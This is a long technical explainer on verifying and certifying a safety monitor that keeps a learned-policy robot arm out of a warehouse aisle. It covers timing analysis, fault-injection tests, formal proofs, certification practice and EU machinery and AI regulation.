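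The program also reserves all its memory at start-up. If a program requests memory while running, it may have to wait while the system searches for a free block, or the request may fail because no free block is large enough. The 61508 Association's guidance emphasises fixed allocation and restricts other allocation to cases such as the start-up sequence.

The developer then has to find the worst-case execution time, the longest the code can take on its processor. One method is to run the code many times and add a margin to the slowest result, but the tests may never trigger the slowest path. Static timing analysis covers all paths. A tool reads the machine code, uses a model of the processor to calculate an upper limit for each block of instructions, and adds up the limits along the slowest path. The total is a safe limit if the processor model and the maximum loop counts are correct, although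 it may be much longer than the code ever takes.

Caches are a major reason for that gap. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and whether a value is there depends on what the program did before. Suppose reading a value takes 10 nanoseconds from the cache and 300 from main memory. A check of 8 spheres against 12 planes, with 8 values per comparison, needs 768 reads. These reads take 0.008 milliseconds if every value is in the cache and 0.23 milliseconds if none is. Both times fit easily into the cycle, so the developer can assume that none of the values are in the cache.

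Under the same assumptions, reading each of a camera's 300,000 measured points once takes 3 milliseconds if all the values are in the cache and 90 milliseconds if none are. A person walks 14 centimetres in the extra 87 milliseconds. If the analysis cannot prove which values are in the cache, the designer has to add that distance to the protective field.

Processors with several cores make the problem harder, because the cores often share a cache and a connection to main memory. A neural network on one core can push the monitor's data out of the cache and delay its reads from memory. Timing measurements made while the other cores were idle don't include these delays, so they can't show how long the monitor might take in use. The developer can lock the monitor's data into the cache, limit how much the other cores may use the memory, or give the monitor its own processor. For a check as small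 as the one at the aisle, a separate simple processor is usually the easiest to justify.

If the timing analysis is wrong and a result arrives late, the controller's watchdog stops the machine unnecessarily, provided that the watchdog and the shut-off it triggers have bounded response times.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The second edition dates from 2010, and its successor makes several changes that affect monitors:

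- **Software faults.** According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultancy's blog post, the software safety requirements must now explicitly cover how the software detects and reports its own faults. IEC (2026) also moves the analysis of software failures from the final assessment to the architecture phase, when a fix is still cheap, and adds requirements for regression testing, the repetition of old tests after a change.
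- **Diagnostics.** IEC (2026) adds requirements for diagnostic functions to the hardware part. Gofore hopes that they will end a recurrent argument with assessors about whether every test needs a further test to check it.
- **Data communication.** The standard now includes the "black channel" approach, in which the designer treats the network as untrustworthy. Sender and receiver add sequence numbers, time limits and checksums to each message, so the receiver can detect a lost, late or altered one. Ordinary network equipment between them then needs no rating.
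- **Independence.** IEC (2026) introduces requirements for the independence of those who check the work. The IEC draft of 2025 has separate minimum levels for verification, validation, and audit and assessment.
- **Existing software.** The rules for reusing software now extend to SC 3 and SC 4.

The second edition remains in force until the new one appears. A standards tracker lists Parts 1, 2 and 3 at the approval stage, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. That page is partly out of date, since it announces a committee draft for early 2026 that IEC had already circulated in February 2025. But its estimate fits the voting date, and Gofore also expects 2027. IEC already numbers the new parts as 2026 editions, so they could appear slightly earlier. A manufacturer starting a new monitor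 now would do well to plan for the new requirements, because the second edition may be replaced before the monitor is finished.

### Is process evidence enough?

A sceptic can object that none of these steps measures how often the software fails, and a team can follow them all and still misunderstand the problem. EL-Sayed adds that the software part of the standard lists techniques without showing which set of them is enough. IEC's draft of Part 1 acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified and that the requirements rest on experience and judgement. It still allows a manufacturer who meets all the requirements to claim the target failure rate.

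In principle, a tester can measure the failure rate directly. If software fails at a constant average rate λ, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than λ, the tester needs about 3/λ hours without a failure. EL-Sayed gives three million hours for SIL 1 and thirty million for SIL 2. Thirty million hours is more than 3,400 years for one monitor, or about three and a half years for a thousand. These figures are for the lowest failure rate in each band, but even the highest rate allowed for SIL 2 would take more than 340 years of running time to demonstrate.

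A manufacturer with thousands of monitors in the field can collect such hours, and IEC says the third edition revises the guidance on using them. The hours count only if the manufacturer has reliable records of failures and the old use resembles the new one. The second condition is hard to meet for the arm. A conventional robot that repeats one path may never have come near its boundary, so a million hours without a failure are weak evidence that the check works. An arm controlled by a learned policy may trigger the check several times a day, from positions that no earlier robot reached.

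Much of the evidence concerns the program as well as the process, which is the best reply to the sceptic. The module test at 1.000 metres found an actual error in the code, and a timing analysis covers every path through the program. For a check of a few lines, a developer can also prove mathematically that it always requests a stop when it should. The sceptic is still right about the number, because "SIL 2" on a piece of software means that its developers took the precautions that experience recommends for that level, not that anyone measured a rate of under one failure in a million hours.

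## How is it shown that the boundary holds?

A team that follows the V-model produces reviews and test reports, but the designer still has to show that the finished arm stays out of the aisle. This requires verification, which checks the monitor against its specification, and validation, which checks the specification against the hazard.

Verification and validation can give different results. Suppose the arm takes 0.48 seconds to stop. It passes verification because the specification permits 0.5 seconds, but the designer sized the protective field for a stop within 0.4 seconds. In the extra 0.08 seconds, an employee walks another 13 centimetres towards the arm. The mistake is in the specification, so verification doesn't detect it. IEC 61508 uses "validation" more narrowly, for the final test against the safety requirements, so a validation report under that standard may not reveal the mistake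 either.

### A test plan for the arm

Under ISO 13849-2, the standard on validating safety-related controls, the validator writes a plan, analyses the design, and adds tests where analysis alone is not enough. Validation covers the behaviour of each safety function, the Category, the figures used to calculate the PFH, the software, and resistance to conditions such as heat and vibration. The validator should be someone who did not design the system. The general requirements for validation moved to ISO 13849-1 in its 2023 edition, but Part 2 still lists the faults to consider in mechanical, pneumatic, hydraulic and electrical parts.

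The first table covers tests without faults. Its limits come from the distance calculations, which are stricter than the specification.

| Test | Method | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Trigger a stop at 1.0 m/s with the heaviest workpiece and the arm stretched out, ten times | Every stop takes at most 0.4 seconds and 0.25 metres |
| Boundary, slow | Move the arm towards the plane at 0.05 m/s from many directions | No part passes the monitored limit by more than 2 centimetres |
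| Boundary, fast | Repeat at 1.0 m/s | No part enters the aisle, which begins 26 centimetres past the limit |
| Detection | Hold a matt black cylinder, as thin as the smallest object the scanner should detect, at points all along the edge of the field | The scanner switches off its outputs at every point |

The slow test shows whether the plane is in the right place, and the fast test also shows the overtravel, which is how far the machine moves past the plane before it stops. Each monitored sphere has to reach the plane first in at least one run. Otherwise, if the gripper always triggers the stop, a sphere that is too small for the elbow could go unnoticed. The cylinder is black to imitate dark clothing.

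Some of the fast runs should reach the limit while the arm is still speeding up. If the arm accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during the 0.1-second reaction time, it travels 33 centimetres past the limit and ends up 7 centimetres inside the aisle. The designer would then have to move the limit back. A separate test program should command these motions, because the learned policy may not produce the worst one during the test. The results then also remain valid for a new version of the policy if it cannot exceed the tested speed, acceleration and load.

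In the second group of tests, the tester deliberately causes faults. This is called fault injection.

| Injected fault | Method | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Cut wire | Disconnect one of the scanner's two output wires | The arm stops and cannot restart until someone repairs the wire |
| Frozen encoder | Hold one joint's reading constant while the joint moves towards the plane | The arm stops before the aisle |
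| Lost messages | Delete one message, then two in a row | The arm continues after one and stops after two |
| Stuck output | Bridge one output so that it stays on, then put the cylinder in the zone | The other output stops the arm, and the controller blocks a restart |
| Invalid number | Send "not a number" as a joint angle | The controller requests a stop within 10 milliseconds |

Testing with a frozen encoder can reveal a mistake in the distances. Suppose the safety controller tolerates a 2-degree difference between the commanded and measured angles, and the designer allowed only 1 centimetre for uncertainty in the arm's position. At a reach of one metre, the gripper can move 3.5 centimetres before the controller detects the fault, so the designer has to reduce the tolerance or move the limit back.

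Fault injection can also support the figure for diagnostic coverage. If the controller's tests detect all of 29 randomly chosen dangerous faults, the tester can claim coverage of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. To claim at least 99 per cent with the same confidence, the tests must detect all of 299 faults. The sample has to reflect how often each fault occurs in service, because a test using only cut wires would not show whether the controller detects memory errors.

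The owner repeats some of the tests once the arm is in use. Brakes wear, so a technician should measure the stopping time regularly, for example once a year. The cylinder test is due whenever someone moves the scanner or the bins, and the slow boundary test whenever someone changes the gripper or the parameters. The controller checks its own outputs and wiring with test pulses, so a technician needs to inject those faults again only after a change to the electronics or software.

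### Why testing cannot establish the failure rate

An arm that passes every test in the plan has stopped correctly a few hundred times, which is little evidence that it meets PL d. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below the highest that PL d allows, it would have to run for three million hours, or some 340 years, without a failure.

Two papers from the early 1990s made this argument for software in aircraft and other critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be one in a billion. Testing one copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. The weakest requirement within PL d is 10,000 times less demanding, but testing a single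 arm against it would also take about 114 years on average to produce a failure, which is too long to be practical.

Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the remaining bugs cause failures more and more rarely, so finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years.

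Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what a tester can conclude from a perfect record. For a tester who knows nothing else about the system, the chance that it runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is:

**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of a full year of continuous running without failure is about 10 per cent.

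A tester usually knows more than that, for instance that the developers have used the same methods successfully before. But even after ten successes in ten earlier projects, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target, according to another formula in the same paper. The formula assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance.

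According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508-3 highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at SIL 4, although Part 7 of the standard recognises that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate this way. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for.

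### What simulation adds

A tester can save time by counting demands, here entries into the bin zone, instead of hours. PL d allows up to one dangerous failure per 1.25 million entries, so the tester needs 3.75 million entries without a dangerous failure. At ten seconds per entry, testing the real arm would still take 14 months without a break, and the repeated stops would wear out its brakes.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the tester connects the real safety controller to a computer that simulates the arm and the scanner. If each simulated entry took half a second, the test would last 22 days. Butler and Finelli agree that such acceleration works for systems that rarely receive an input and respond quickly. But the boundary check processes new positions every 5 milliseconds, and faults can depend on how long the controller has been running. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after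 49.7 days, so a 22-day test would end before the overflow.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the oracle, the program that decides whether each result is correct. If the oracle calculates the gripper's position with the same code and the same wrong gripper length as the monitor, it will approve all 3.75 million results. A better oracle would use separately written code and the arm's exact shape from the design drawings.

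Hardware-in-the-loop tests can serve as evidence about the controller's actual program, its timing and its response to faults. They are also the safest way to inject a fault that might damage the arm, such as a brake that fails at full speed. They do not show that the real brakes are strong enough or that the scanner detects dark trousers.

A simulation without the real controller supports weaker claims, but it helps the designer choose tests. The designer can simulate a stop from 100,000 combinations of posture and speed, then repeat the worst twenty on the real arm. If a real stop is longer than the simulated one, the designer has to correct the simulation before relying on any of its other results.

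### Proving containment in one dimension

However many cases a tester runs, others remain. A formal proof covers all of them, but only for a mathematical model of the machine. The simplest useful model has an arm that moves straight towards the aisle, and five quantities:

- s is the distance left between the arm and the aisle.
- v is the arm's speed towards the aisle.
- b is the weakest braking the arm can deliver.
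- A is the strongest acceleration its motors can produce.
- T is the longest time from one check until braking ordered at the next check takes effect.

The property to prove is that s never falls below zero. This is hard to prove directly, because an arm moving at full speed one centimetre from the aisle satisfies it but can no longer stop in time. The proof therefore uses a stronger condition, which must hold at every moment and is called an invariant:

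**s ≥ v² / (2b)**

The right side is the braking distance, so the invariant means that the arm always has enough room to stop. To preserve it, the monitor lets the arm continue only if:

**s ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2b)**

The first two terms add up to the farthest the arm can travel in time T, and the last is the braking distance from the highest speed it can reach in that time. If the condition fails, the monitor brakes the arm to a standstill. The proof has three steps.

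1. **Start.** The arm stands still on its own side of the boundary. Its braking distance is zero and s is at least zero, so the invariant holds.
2. **Continue.** The arm has passed a check. Whatever the policy commands during time T, the arm uses up at most vT + ½AT² of the distance and goes no faster than v + AT. The check left enough room for both, so the invariant still holds when braking could next begin, and at every moment before that.
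3. **Brake.** After t seconds of braking at rate b, the arm has travelled vt − ½bt². Its speed is now v − bt, so it needs (v − bt)² / (2b) to stop, which equals v² / (2b) − vt + ½bt². The distance left and the distance needed have shrunk by the same amount, so the invariant still holds. Stronger braking only leaves more room.

These steps cover everything the arm can do in the model. Since a braking distance is never negative, s is never negative either, and the arm never enters the aisle.

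At 1.0 metre per second, with T at 0.1 seconds, b at 3.33 metres per second squared and no acceleration, the monitor has to brake when 0.25 metres remain, which is the overtravel calculated earlier. With an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it has to brake when 0.33 metres remain.

The proof assumes nothing about what the policy will do except the limit on acceleration, so it suits a learned controller well. It does rely on b, T and correct measurements of s and v. The value of b comes from the stopping test and T from the timing analysis, and the slow boundary test checks s. If worn brakes deliver 20 per cent less than b, the arm needs almost 4 centimetres more to stop, and the proof no longer applies to it.

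### From a model to a real machine

A real arm has several joints and moves in three dimensions, so engineers use software to construct such proofs and check each step. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. In its notation, the result above would read:

**start → [(check; move)\*] s ≥ 0**

The asterisk means that the cycle repeats any number of times. The square brackets mean that the condition holds after every possible execution of the program inside them (*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, 2025).

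Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used the tool's predecessor to prove several kinds of safety. "Static safety" means the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. "Passive safety" means the robot is standing still if a moving obstacle hits it, which resembles the aim of the bin-zone function. "Passive friendly safety" also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it. The proofs use symbols for quantities such as maximum speed and braking power, so they hold for any values an engineer inserts. They still assume a known top speed for obstacles, which a running employee would exceed if the designer had inserted a walking speed.

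In earlier work by the same group, the prover carried out 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically, according to the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018). The remaining steps need a specialist, which makes such proofs expensive for a single machine.

Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a proof cannot show whether its model is realistic. A companion tool, ModelPlex, addresses this by generating a monitor from the model, with a proof that the monitor is correct. On the arm, such a monitor would compare each measured movement with the model and trigger a fallback if the arm sped up by more than A allows or braked more weakly than b. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes using ModelPlex to restrict reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to actions that the proof permits.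 But the monitor detects weak brakes only when the arm is already braking, which is too late for a fallback that uses the same brakes.

In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (October 2026), Ishii applied a similar procedure by hand to Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. Ishii proved that a simplified model of the vehicle reaches its target point within a set margin, then used recorded simulation runs to check whether the actual software stayed within the model's conditions. The software reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second. The result covers following a route but not avoiding obstacles. A position margin of that size would use up most or all of the arm's 26-centimetre setback.

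### Proofs about the program

A proof about motion can still fail in practice if the program calculates the position wrongly. NASA's *PolyCARP* is an open-source package of algorithms that can check, for example, whether a drone is inside a permitted area drawn as a polygon. One method counts how many times the polygon's outline winds around the drone's position. A count of zero means the drone is outside.

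Computers round numbers, and rounding can change the count. In *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, Moscato, Titolo and colleagues found a point, almost exactly on an edge, that the program placed inside the polygon but exact arithmetic placed outside. The program can also miscount single edges when the point is far away. The researchers suspected these errors cancel out in the total but knew of no proof.

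Their solution replaces each comparison with a stricter one. The old program tested whether x was at least zero, and the new one tests whether x is at least e, the largest possible rounding error. If x is too close to zero to decide, the program returns a warning. The team proved that whenever the C program gives an answer instead of a warning, exact arithmetic would give the same answer. A monitor that uses the program has to treat the warning as a violation, just as the corrected boundary check treats an invalid number as a violation.

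The proof applies to polygons whose edges do not cross, and it assumes that a winding count of zero means "outside". NASA had proved only that this method agrees with another algorithm, because a proof from the geometric definition would be much harder.

NASA also uses a method that takes less work to check that code matches a verified algorithm. *The MINERVA Software Development Process*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, describes running the code and the verified specification on the same test cases and comparing the outputs. This can catch ordinary programming mistakes, but it covers only the chosen cases.

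Even a proof about C code does not cover the compiler's mistakes. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) addresses this problem for monitors written in a specialised language called Copilot. Its tool automatically proves that a monitor's compiled code behaves as the specification requires. Someone still has to validate the specification, because the tool would not detect a boundary plane specified in the wrong place.

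### Shapes and learned invariants

Many proofs treat the machine as a point, although real machines have width. *Automatic Certification of the Active Corner Method for Collision Avoidance* (Kheterpal, Slagel and colleagues, 2026) automates proofs for a rectangle moving along a known path. The method follows the rectangle's two outermost corners and marks everything between their tracks as unsafe. Where the path turns, a different pair of corners becomes outermost and the marked area can miss a small notch, so the method adds the whole rectangle at that point to the unsafe area.

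Their software generated each of ten example proofs in under a second, and the theorem prover took 8 to 65 seconds to check each one. The attempt also exposed a gap in the original method, which held a path constant beyond the ends of each segment only if the path was made of several pieces. Single curves need this rule too, since without it some points that the rectangle would hit counted as safe. The method can't cover a learned policy whose path nobody knows in advance, but it could certify a fixed retreat path.

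An invariant is hard to find by hand for a machine with many joints. Engineers can instead train a neural network to supply one as a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the machine. The number must be at least zero for every starting state and negative for every unsafe state. Once it is at least zero, the machine's motion must never make it negative. In the one-dimensional example, s − v² / (2b) is such a function.

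A learned barrier function may be wrong, and checking it everywhere is rarely feasible. The arm's six joint angles and six joint speeds give 12 dimensions, so a grid with 100 points along each would have 10²⁴ points. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that runs while the machine is operating and checks only the states it could reach in the near future, and demonstrates the method on a satellite rendezvous task. If a machine needs 0.4 seconds to stop and is observed every 5 milliseconds, the monitor would have to check 0.41 seconds ahead and finish each check within 5 milliseconds.

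The published proofs rest on different assumptions:

| Work | Sensors | Motion | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsch and colleagues | Measurement errors stay within known bounds | Acceleration, braking and obstacle speed stay within known bounds | The robot reacts within a known time |
| Ishii | The simulator reports position and speed | The car follows a simplified steering model | Control steps have a maximum length |
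| Moscato and colleagues | The reported position is correct | None, because the program checks one position at a time | None |
| Kheterpal and colleagues | The obstacle's position is exact | The rectangle follows a known path without rotating | None, because the proof covers the whole path |
| Henzinger and colleagues | The monitor observes the state at fixed intervals | The predicted region contains every state the machine can reach | Each check finishes within one interval |

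For the arm beside the aisle, the property most worth proving is that the compiled boundary check always requests a stop when a sphere reaches the plane. This proof is feasible because the check's arithmetic is simpler than PolyCARP's. A proof about the motion of all six joints would take far more work and would still depend on a braking figure that a technician has to measure.

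## Who certifies the function, and what does the certificate cover?

A factory owner cannot repeat the analyses and tests behind a safety function, so the owner relies on someone else to have checked them. For the arm beside the aisle, the checker may be an independent assessor or only the company that built the installation, depending on the product, the country and what the manufacturer chose to pay for.

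| Party | Task |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Develops the product, collects the evidence and answers for the result |
| Integrator | Combines the arm, gripper, scanner and controller into a working installation, called a robot cell |
| Assessor | Examines the evidence on behalf of a certification body, such as TÜV Rheinland or exida |
| Accreditation body | Checks that certification bodies, inspection bodies and laboratories are competent and impartial |
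| Notified body | Carries out the assessments that EU law requires, after a member state has notified the European Commission of its appointment |

Many certification bodies are also notified bodies, but most of the certificates they issue for safety functions are voluntary.

### From concept to certificate

Suppose the maker of the arm's safety controller wants a certificate for PL d and SIL 2. Certifiers divide the work differently, but it usually includes these steps:

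1. **Concept review.** The manufacturer submits the safety requirements and a block diagram. The assessor looks for mistakes that would be expensive to fix later, such as a clock that both channels share.
2. **Safety plan.** The manufacturer names the people, methods and reviews for each phase. The assessor checks that the reviewers are independent enough for the level.
3. **Process audit.** The assessor visits the developers and asks for records, for example the minutes of a particular design review and proof that someone corrected the faults it found.
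4. **Hardware review.** The assessor recalculates part of the failure analysis and questions its assumptions, such as a diagnostic coverage of 99 per cent.
5. **Software review.** The assessor traces a sample of the requirements through to their tests.
6. **Witnessed tests.** The manufacturer injects faults while the assessor watches. A laboratory tests the controller under heat, vibration and electrical interference.
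7. **Report and decision.** The assessor writes a report, and a colleague who took no part in the assessment decides whether to issue the certificate.
8. **Surveillance.** The certifier returns at intervals to check that the factory still builds the same controller and investigates failures in the field.

The assessor examines samples and can miss mistakes outside them. The manufacturer also pays the assessor and can choose a different one next time. Accreditation limits this conflict of interest. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, requires the separate decision in step 7 and forbids certifiers from consulting for their clients.

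A certificate covers the version that the assessor examined. For each change, the certifier uses the manufacturer's impact analysis to decide which steps to repeat. Replacing a resistor with an equivalent one may need only a new row in the failure analysis. A new processor changes the failure rates, the timing and the compiler, so the manufacturer has to repeat most of steps 4 to 6.

Retraining the arm's learned policy does not affect the controller's certificate if the policy cannot influence the controller, although a faster arm may need longer separation distances.

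### What the Mantis certificate covers

In February 2026, Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announced a certificate from SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS. The MR-1 is an arm that detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed, so that it can work without a fence. A buyer needs more information than the announcement contains:

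| Item | Why it matters | What Mantis Robotics announced |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and edition | The 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218-1 set different requirements | ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, without editions |
| Product version | New firmware may fall outside the certificate | MR-1, without version numbers |
| Safety functions | A rating applies to a particular function | 47 functions, without a list |
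| Level | The risk assessment requires a minimum | PL d for all of them |
| Response time | It determines the separation distance | Not given |
| Conditions of use | The rating may depend on mounting, load or lighting | Not given |

Companies normally put such details in the certificate and the safety manual, so their absence from a press release is not evidence of a weak product. A buyer should ask for both documents and check that the certificate appears in the certifier's records.

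Some of the claims are less impressive than they sound. ISO 10218-1 has long required PL d of nearly every industrial robot. The MR-1 moves at up to 10 metres per second, so it cannot qualify for the lower level that the 2025 edition allows for very weak, slow robots. Mantis Robotics compares its 47 functions with 17 in the most common robots, but a count does not show whether any of them suits a given hazard.

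The missing response time matters most. With the 0.1-second reaction time assumed for the arm beside the aisle, a tool moving at 10 metres per second would travel 1 metre before braking began, which is more than the MR-1's 0.9-metre reach. The arm therefore has to slow down well before a person comes close, and checking whether it can requires both the detection range and the response time.

Mantis Robotics credits the arm's performance to "proprietary Physical AI" but does not say whether the certified detection uses a learned component. If it does, the buyer should ask how SGS Fimko assessed that component, because ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for learned components.

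### Certified, capable and inspected

The chip maker NVIDIA uses several of these terms in a post launching Halos for Robotics, a safety platform of computers and software for robots. The terms describe different kinds of evidence.

| Wording | What it usually means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | A certification body assessed a named version and issued a certificate | The MR-1 arm |
| SIL 3 capable | A designer may use the part in a SIL 3 function by following its safety manual | The separate safety processor in NVIDIA's robot computer |
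| Inspected | Someone examined a design or product against stated requirements and wrote a report | NVIDIA's concept for automated trailer loading, which TÜV Rheinland inspected |
| Designed to | The manufacturer reports that it followed the standard | Any product without an outside assessment |

Inspecting the trailer-loading concept, for example, does not certify a warehouse that later uses it. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* page describes the company's hardware as "safety certifiable" near the top but "certified" near the bottom. The page also refers readers to the current certification documents, which are the right place to check the exact configuration and scope.

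NVIDIA runs its own inspection lab, where a robot maker can have experts check whether it has integrated the Halos components correctly and met their AI and cybersecurity requirements. The lab issues an inspection certificate and a report, which the robot maker takes to a certification body such as TÜV SÜD, SGS or UL Solutions. That body decides whether to issue the final certificate. Agility, for instance, is using the lab for its humanoid Digit before seeking third-party certification.

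NVIDIA says this arrangement dramatically reduces the time and cost of certification because nobody has to assess the platform from scratch, but it gives no figures. The saving is plausible because NVIDIA's engineers know the platform better than any outsider and can find integration mistakes while the design is still easy to change.

However, NVIDIA also sells the platform, so it benefits when its customers pass. Its staff may check a customer's work carefully but accept their own company's assumptions too easily. NVIDIA leads the international groups responsible for IEC 61508 and for a draft specification on AI in safety functions. Its expertise is useful to those groups, but its involvement leaves fewer people in the process who have no stake in the platform.

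Accreditation provides a partial check. ANAB, a US accreditation body, has accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. The standard's 2012 edition distinguishes three types of body, and only Type A must be independent of the companies that design, make or supply what it inspects. The lab inspects systems built on computers from NVIDIA, its owner, so it could hardly meet that condition, although NVIDIA writes that the lab "independently reviews" those systems. The certification body should therefore treat the lab's report as evidence from the supplier and repeat some of the checks on NVIDIA's own components.

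### Why certified parts do not make a certified cell

Suppose the integrator buys a certified arm, scanner and safety controller for the installation beside the aisle. Each of these mistakes would make the cell unsafe while all three certificates remained valid:

- The scanner's manual requires the integrator to connect both output wires, but the integrator connects one. A single fault can now disable the bin-zone function.
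- The integrator calculates the protective field for a lighter workpiece than the arm will carry, so the arm stops too late.
- The application software links the scanner's signal to a pause in the program instead of the protective stop.

The two parts of ISO 10218 reflect this division. Although the headline of the Mantis announcement refers to "ISO 10218", the certificate is for Part 1, which covers only the robot. It therefore does not cover a customer's gripper, workpiece or layout.

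EU law also treats the cell as a product in its own right. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, defines "machinery" to include several machines arranged to work as a whole. The integrator normally counts as the cell's manufacturer, but a factory that builds a cell for its own use takes on that role.

A robot arm that cannot yet perform a specific task counts as "partly completed machinery". Its maker supplies a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions, and the integrator completes the assessment. Mantis Robotics says the MR-1 carries the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. A buyer should ask whether that declaration covers a complete application or only the arm.

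### Self-declaration in the EU

Most machines reach the EU market without an outside assessment. The manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles the technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. Industrial robot cells normally follow this route, called internal production control in EU law.

If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* added both parts of the robot standard EN ISO 10218:2025 to the list on 7 September 2026, along with the new edition of ISO 13855 on separation distances. According to IBF Solutions, the robot standard's listing had been in doubt because of a copyright question that followed a European Court of Justice ruling.

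This listing will last only 135 days. It applies under the 2006 Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. The European Commission repeals the Directive's entire list the same day, and the standards then need a new listing under the Regulation. The first such list was still pending in April 2026, according to draft minutes from the Commission's expert group on machinery (MEG, 2026). There is no transition period, as the law firm Gowling WLG notes in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). An arm that first reaches the market in February 2027 must therefore meet the new rules, even if the manufacturer sold identical arms in December.

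Annex I sets stricter routes for products classed as especially risky under the Regulation. Part A always requires a notified body. Under Part B, according to MEG, the manufacturer may declare conformity alone only if it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

| Product in the example | Place in Annex I | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cell with a conventional scanner | Not listed | Self-declaration |
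| Scanner or safety controller sold separately | Part B | Self-declaration with harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body |
| Person detector that uses self-evolving machine learning as a safety function | Part A | Notified body |

If the listing came late, the integrator could therefore still declare the cell's conformity but would have to demonstrate it without the presumption, while the scanner's maker would need a notified body.

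When a notified body is required, it can examine a sample of the product and its technical file (type-examination), approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or verify a single unit. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, includes these procedures in its list of the Regulation's annexes. Type-examination suits a mass-produced scanner, and unit verification suits a one-off machine.

Later changes can restart the process. Under the Regulation, a "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. If the factory installs a new policy that moves the arm faster, and then has to add a second scanner and reprogram the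 safety controller, the change probably qualifies. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties.

### When does machine learning need a notified body?

Part A has six categories. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, one covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour. Another covers machines with such systems built in.

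The arm's learned policy belongs to neither category if it only moves parts and the conventional monitor enforces the boundary. A neural network that detects people in the bin zone and triggers the stop would ensure a safety function. Whether it needs a notified body then depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is not among the Regulation's 38 definitions.

On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after delivery, so it excludes a network with frozen weights. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, as well as a requirement Gowling WLG describes that a machine must stay within defined limits however its behaviour evolves during operation.

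On the broad reading, frozen networks also count as self-evolving. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) argues that the evolution took place during training and becomes visible during operation. Gowling WLG also concludes that any machine using machine learning for a safety function will need a notified body.

The Regulation's criteria for Part A give the broad reading some support. They include a lack of suitable harmonised standards and uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technology, and both problems also affect frozen networks. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a manufacturer of such a detector would be wise to plan for a notified body, since wrongly going without one could force it to withdraw the product.

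### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act of 2024 would have added a second set of rules for such a detector. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

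Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those listed under the AI Act to obtain the presumption of conformity. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, concludes that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments under the two laws, but that this will depend on what the Commission writes.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change for leaving machinery in a "two-year limbo". It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and never triggers the emergency brake. Afterwards, there is no record that anyone could use to tell whether the sensors, the training data or the model were at fault.

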